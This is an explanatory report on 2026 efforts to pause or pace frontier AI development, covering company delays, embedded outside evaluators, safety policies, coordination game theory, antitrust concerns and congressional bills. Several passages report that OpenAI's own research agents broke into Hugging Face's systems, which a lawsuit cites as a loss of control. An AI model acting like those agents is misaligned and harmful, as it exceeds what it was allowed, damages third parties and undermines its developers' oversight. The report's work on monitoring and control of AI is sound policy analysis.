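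Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help with research on its successors. The wait does not apply to work on alignment, security and safety, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches. The exemption is sensible, but some research is both safety and capability work, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

### Who could check

Nearly everything known about the timing of these pauses comes from the companies that imposed them. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company also decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

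The best outside evidence for Anthropic's delay is the prospectus it issued on 26 October, before its shares went on sale to the public. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus also predates Amodei's essay by five weeks, so he is unlikely to have invented the delay for publicity.

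Outside researchers have checked OpenAI's safeguards more than its pauses. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation of the agents' conduct in the July break-in. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since patched everything affecting the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

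On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor with that access could probably tell whether the run had stopped. But the agreements came too late for the pauses of August and September, and the announced assignments cover how models behave and whether the safeguards work, not whether a run has stopped.

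*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger thezvi, describes the terms on which Apollo will assess OpenAI and what it can publish. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects what readers can judge. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

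Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, and critics found these terms much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Her remarks appear in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

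Her point about employees matters particularly for pauses, because an engineer would know if a supposedly stopped run had continued under another name, and it might not appear in the official documents. A court might eventually see such evidence, since California has sued OpenAI and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records. The suit alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

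OpenAI has also published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. In principle, an outsider could look for a pause in these figures, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity would also be a poor guide to the pauses of 2026, because OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of producing gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses those gains, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report.

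### What the pauses cost, and whether rivals gained

OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards came at "great cost" but published no total. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that investigating the break-in used $4 million to $15 million of computing. The estimate does not include the training that OpenAI put off.

If 100,000 chips stood idle for two weeks, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the loss would be roughly $67 million. The true figure could be far lower, because a company can use the chips for other research or for serving customers while a training run is paused. OpenAI probably lost more from the delay and the demands on its scarce engineers than from idle hardware.

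Pausing may also have helped the company keep its staff. Several leaders of its safety and ethics work had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The pauses' effect on OpenAI's release schedule is hard to see. Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6's general release, not much longer than the 49-day median gap that R&D World cited for one leading company in 2026. OpenAI might have released Astra sooner without the pauses, but no outsider knows the release date it originally planned.

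Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during OpenAI's 11-day halt. Neither company waited for OpenAI, but each must have done most of the work on its model beforehand, so the launches don't show that either gained from the halt.

Tech Trenches makes a similar argument about Anthropic. The company released Opus 5.5 in September and new Fable and Mythos models in November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay was widely reported. The commentary concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, though it concedes that a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares.

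The product launches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a delay to pretraining would not affect models that were already finished. Any setback would appear in 2027, if Anthropic's next generation of models arrives later than a competitor's. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would let a rival working at full speed halve it.

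Anthropic may have given up more by restricting Mythos Preview than by delaying its next model. In October Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally during those months, so it mostly lost time in the market. A training delay also postpones the next model its own researchers would use.

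InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its halt as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position can't tell whether its pause makes the industry safer or only lets a less careful rival catch up.

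## Company promises to stop and the call to slow down together

AI companies had written down conditions for a pause well before 2026. In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop training or releasing a model if the model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready. The company sets the terms early, when it has no finished product waiting for release and no rival has just launched one. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

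### What companies have promised

By late 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a company should set a measurable level of danger, pair it with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and commit to pausing if it cannot meet that standard. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

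Those grades are for whole policies. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when writing about pausing, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell when a company ought to have stopped. The marks are low partly because the field is young, but a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%.

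The study graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. California law may discourage clear promises, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, and a vague promise avoids that risk.

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is firmer than most. Anthropic's promise used to be firm too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, makes the promise depend on what competitors do.

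| Policy and situation | What the company promises | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | Not to train or deploy a model whose risks its safeguards cannot keep acceptable | Adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | To halt development of a model at the Critical level | Safeguards specified to a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, when it is clearly ahead | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | That argument, or the loss of its lead |
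| Anthropic, version 3.4, when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | To delay as needed until it matches them | Matching them |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, in any other situation | To "strongly consider" pausing | Anthropic's own judgement |

The last row covers the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has made no definite promise for that case.

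Both firm promises in version 3.4 also apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly caused the doubling. The policy sets thresholds for four dangers, and hacking is not one of them. Claude Mythos Preview could therefore alarm banks and governments without triggering either promise, no matter how far Anthropic was ahead of its rivals.

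### How Anthropic weakened its pledge

Anthropic made the change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

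The company's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others went on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic had also hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would turn such policies into law. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company judged these hopes only partly fulfilled.

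thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was giving up hard barriers and would now rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He still thought it more honest to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly later, or to rewrite them just before a release.

Anthropic is right that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping, but its old pledge did not depend on that. Anthropic says the earlier policy limited the risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A company can decline to add a danger even when others will add it anyway. If every developer waits for strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, none has to be the first to stop.

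The new policy does make it somewhat harder for Anthropic to decide whatever is convenient for it. If the company wants to go ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. In April Anthropic added that it might pause even when neither of its firm promises applied, and later in the year it did pause. But rivals deciding whether to slow down have little reason to count on Anthropic pausing when it hasn't promised to.

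### Why a company may continue when it would rather slow down

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and continuing at full speed. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is a better result for that company.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

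If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies face the choice again with each generation of models, which can change the result. Suppose each company slows down as long as the other does, but never slows down again once it catches the other cheating. Let *d* be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the present one. Slowing down every time is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Slowing down is at least as good as cheating if *d* is one third or more.

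That assumes A notices immediately when B cheats. If A takes two rounds to find out, B gets 4 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.58 for slowing to be worthwhile. Inspectors who can spot a breach quickly therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if they cannot punish anyone.

Repetition helps much less if one round can decide the race. A company that expects AI to build its own successors may think that a lead gained now will be permanent, so the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it.

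A shared rule with penalties can work even if the companies face the choice only once. A penalty worth 2 would cut the reward for continuing alone from 4 to 2, and the reward when both continue from 1 to −1. Slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the other company did. The penalty has to exceed what a company gains by continuing, so it would have to be very large if the prize were permanent dominance.

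The table may also be too pessimistic. A company afraid of a serious accident might value racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then slow down if it trusted its rival to do the same, and continue only if it didn't. Companies like that need evidence about each other more than penalties. Much of the disagreement about voluntary pacing is about whether the leading companies have these payoffs or the ones in the table.

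OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026 without a promise from the other, which the original table doesn't predict. OpenAI had just seen its agents break into another company, so carrying on unchanged risked another break-in. The stops were also short, and a company may accept a few weeks' delay but still refuse to slow down indefinitely by itself.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and all pause if any model fails. A company that found and reported a danger would then not bear the whole burden of doing so. But every participant would also have a reason to argue about what counts as a failure, since one company's test result would make the others pause.

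### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

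The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, a phrase that later appeared in a lawsuit.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN quotes that passage but introduces the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, which goes further than the text. The signatories explained that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not propose a speed, a date or a threshold for using that option.

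That restraint probably helped to attract so many signatures, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to develop the means to do so. It also let companies endorse the letter without changing anything they were doing. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

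### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, arguing that companies should start slowing down now. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

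He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

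Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought the other steps were harder and did not insist on a strict order. In terms of the payoff table, his evaluators would provide evidence about each company's conduct, and the limits would be the common rule.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument answers one complaint about the six-month pause, that nobody knew what to do with the time. It is less convincing as a reason for waiting until 2026, since companies could have used those years to build the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI lacked in July.

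The replies came quickly, and each executive endorsed something a little different. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would restrict access without slowing the race inside the companies. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also endorsed a variation.

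Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Delays that each company decides for itself can address faults in its own models, but they don't address Amodei's worry that AI research as a whole is accelerating.

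### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

By December, the plan had advanced furthest on embedded evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the July break-in, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits.

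Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can object to those redactions publicly without revealing what it had to leave out. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

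METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

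Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that the arrangement was big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established procedure. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says its evaluators may not own shares in it or depend on it financially.

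METR's access has already been useful. In November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That sounds close to the doubling that would make a model "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, but the two measures may differ. In July Anthropic specified that AI's contribution does not count if overall progress stays constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Outsiders can now at least ask the company whether it has reached its own threshold.

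OpenAI's four assessors have less access, and the White House Accord's promise of external auditors is voluntary. An agreement on pace would need evaluators to tell each company whether its competitors had slowed down, and no company is known to have allowed this. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, but those details would give a rival the clearest evidence of whether Anthropic had kept its word. An evaluator could confirm compliance without publishing them, provided the rivals trusted the evaluator.

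### What happened to the other two steps

By early December the leading companies had not announced any common limit on the pace of development. Anthropic had decided on its own to delay its next model and to wait 14 days before letting new models help with research. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google evidently did not hold back its products, though this doesn't show that it sped up in response.

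Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier. He still considered a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thought companies could build it safely.

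The speed limit shows how much competition matters. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. For now, Anthropic will wait only about a sixth to a quarter as long, though it may extend its wait.

Amodei also defended what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose it. This changes companies' incentives because it rewards the careful company at once. But he admitted that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards safer practices and a race towards superintelligence. If even the best practices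 are inadequate, as he believes, the gain in safety doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on joint limits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a pacing deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Companies also lack official guidance. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from aicentral, reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

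The antitrust risk depends on what companies do together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so a company that delays its own model has little to fear from it. Sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities is easier to defend than agreeing that nobody will train a stronger model before spring. Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss limits on pace. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. That is true of bringing in evaluators, because each company can invite its own.

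Four subscribers to AI services soon filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (now the owner of xAI) and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but object to leaving the matter to what their lawyer called "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

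The plaintiffs' case looks weak on the public record, because posting "Dario is right" is much weaker than promising to delay a model. They would need evidence of an agreement. The lawsuit may still discourage companies from making one, or from discussing it in writing.

### Who gains from a slower race

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that slow down together can keep their positions and spend less on the race while their customers wait longer for better products. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also noted the awkward timing of Amodei's September essay, which appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

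Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, similarly argued that Amodei's proposed law would let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else, because only large laboratories can afford the lawyers that complex rules require. He also complained that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but said nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

A limit that applies only at the frontier would at first help newcomers, because it would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. It would become a barrier later, when a newcomer reached the frontier and had to pay for the same evaluators, security and paperwork as companies with far more revenue. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a small company with a very dangerous model would be a poor candidate for an exemption.

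A rule can make people safer and also profit companies, so Amodei's argument could be right even if Anthropic would benefit. That benefit is still a good reason not to let Anthropic and its rivals draft the rule alone. A public law would also ease the antitrust problem, because companies could each obey it without making a deal with one another.

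## Bills in Congress: a ban, licensing and emergency stop orders

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law giving officials clear power to stop a frontier model, but its members had proposed several. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written rules for it. Three other bills would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models while most development continued.

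### The bill that would impose a moratorium

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing scheme to follow the pause.

The permanent ban covers any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The wording comes from the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

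The definition narrowed in the three weeks before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, also covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could have argued that models already on sale met that test, but it is harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains, as the narrower definition requires. Neither summary names a way to measure this, so somebody would still have to choose the domains, the tests and the people for comparison.

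A less noticed clause of the bill, reported by Roll Call, also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. This clause may matter more for current models because, read literally, it could cover products people already use, such as the OpenAI models rated High in biology.

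The sponsors may intend something milder for such models, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. One of their examples is carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. But defenders need the same hacking skill, so it would be more practical to require training and monitoring that keep a model within its instructions.

The pause on advanced development would last until the department was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Like the gain-of-function funding pause, it would end when officials finished a procedure, whether or not anyone had shown that AI was safe. That earlier pause lasted more than three years, even though the agencies involved already existed. Sanders and Casar's pause would require a new cabinet department, with money from Congress and a head confirmed by the Senate. The president would also control much of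 the timetable, and could shorten the pause by approving weak rules quickly or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting outside a company. The sponsors compare these terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit assets and lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove that an executive meant to build a superintelligence, but an executive who was honestly surprised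 by the result of training would probably not be committing a crime.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety systems team, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

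Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on building data centres, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. It would limit the industry's growth, but companies could still train new models in their existing data centres.

### What a computing threshold would catch

A pause on "advanced" AI needs a rule for which systems count as advanced, and lawmakers often use training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, S. 2938, sets the threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The energy secretary could propose another definition, subject to approval by Congress.

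A pause might cover every new system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is about the scale of GPT-4. A company with 100,000 chips, roughly the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, would reach that threshold in less than three days, assuming each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that speed.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
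|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | Nearly 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The lower threshold would cover every company at the frontier and many behind it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale by June 2025, over a year before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The owners of those models could presumably keep selling them, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but they could not train replacements of the same size. The bill would therefore stop work on models that do not threaten anyone's network, since even the best models of early 2025 failed AISI's expert-level hacking challenges.

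A threshold based on hacking ability would cover far fewer models. The classified benchmark in President Trump's June executive order, for example, is aimed at models like Claude Mythos Preview and would let a company train a huge but harmless model without interference. But nobody can apply such a threshold until there is a model to test. By then the company has finished much of the training and may already be using the model in its research.

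Computing is the more practical trigger for a halt to training, because a company can estimate how much a run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips. But it is a poor guide to which finished models to hold back. Better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, and a small model trained specially for hacking might never reach the threshold. A sensible law could use computing to decide which models officials examine, and test results to decide which ones they block.

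Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty. If its operations count towards the total, the pause would stop companies from updating models already above the threshold as well as from training new ones. If they do not count, companies could continue a kind of training that produces some of the largest gains in ability.

### Three bills that would let officials block a model

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills that would let most AI development continue. Two had appeared in the previous week. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The third is a revision of the FRONTIER Act by Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat. Each bill would create a new regulator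 in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Training | Internal use | Release | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | CAISI can limit how fast abilities grow, or what goes into development | Government tests come first | Commerce Secretary can block it | Government staff inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Outside the licence | Outside the licence | Needs approval | Independent organisations |
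| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Disclosure and audits when AI helps build AI | Disclosure and audits when AI helps build AI | Government can block a dangerous model | Independent organisations |

The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could make a company set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to its models. It could also require a given level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

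That would be the first American law on pacing. CAISI could check a limit on inputs, such as chips and operations, from a company's records. To limit the growth of abilities, it would need a reliable measure of them, but the best models already pass most of AISI's hacking tasks. A limit on inputs is cruder but would be harder for a company to dispute.

The SAFE draft would also make a developer liable for unintended actions that its model takes against other people or companies. This liability would apply at every stage of a model's life, without the need for an inspector. If a research model broke into another company, its developer would have to pay even if it had not planned to sell the model.

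The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its main benefit would be to give a legal basis to decisions that officials already make informally, such as the approvals of summer 2026. The licence would not slow what a company does with a model before asking to release it.

Trahan's bill has changed the most. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a 269-page discussion draft in June, then introduced its rules for frontier models separately on 23 July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary would license the organisations that audit AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy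 Roundup* that the revision adds disclosure and audits for models that help build their successors. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, so the auditors would have less to measure a company against.

The June draft also left out companies with little revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company counted as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas California and New York use revenue only to decide which developers count as large. The draft would not have covered a well-funded start-up, which might train a very capable model before it has sold anything.

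OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how differently these bills would work. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, so a licence for releases would not have applied to it. The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act might not have applied either, because the break-in was serious but hardly a catastrophe, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week after it started. Under the SAFE draft, government staff would have tested the model before OpenAI used it internally, if the law counted running a model in an evaluation as internal use. A company could argue that an evaluation is not internal use, so the final text should specify whether it is.

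The SAFE draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold during the wait. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would lack the embedded testers who could best advise him when to do so. CAISI's voluntary agreements would fill only part of that gap.

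An order to halt a model also depends on the developer being able to halt it. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, announced a similar bill in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Neither bill would do much about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

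### Stop powers already in force

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so this power applies mainly at release and afterwards. California, New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus among regulators on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, a requirement that does not give regulators the power to stop a model. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer does not need the state's approval to release a model. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. A large fine might persuade a company to delay a release, but a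 company willing to pay the fine could still go ahead.

### The case against: China and lost benefits

President Trump's main objection is that AI is a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, and he told the UN General Assembly that his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He has also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. In the same speech he said he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so his term for all AI is now nearly the same as "superintelligence", which Sanders wants to ban.

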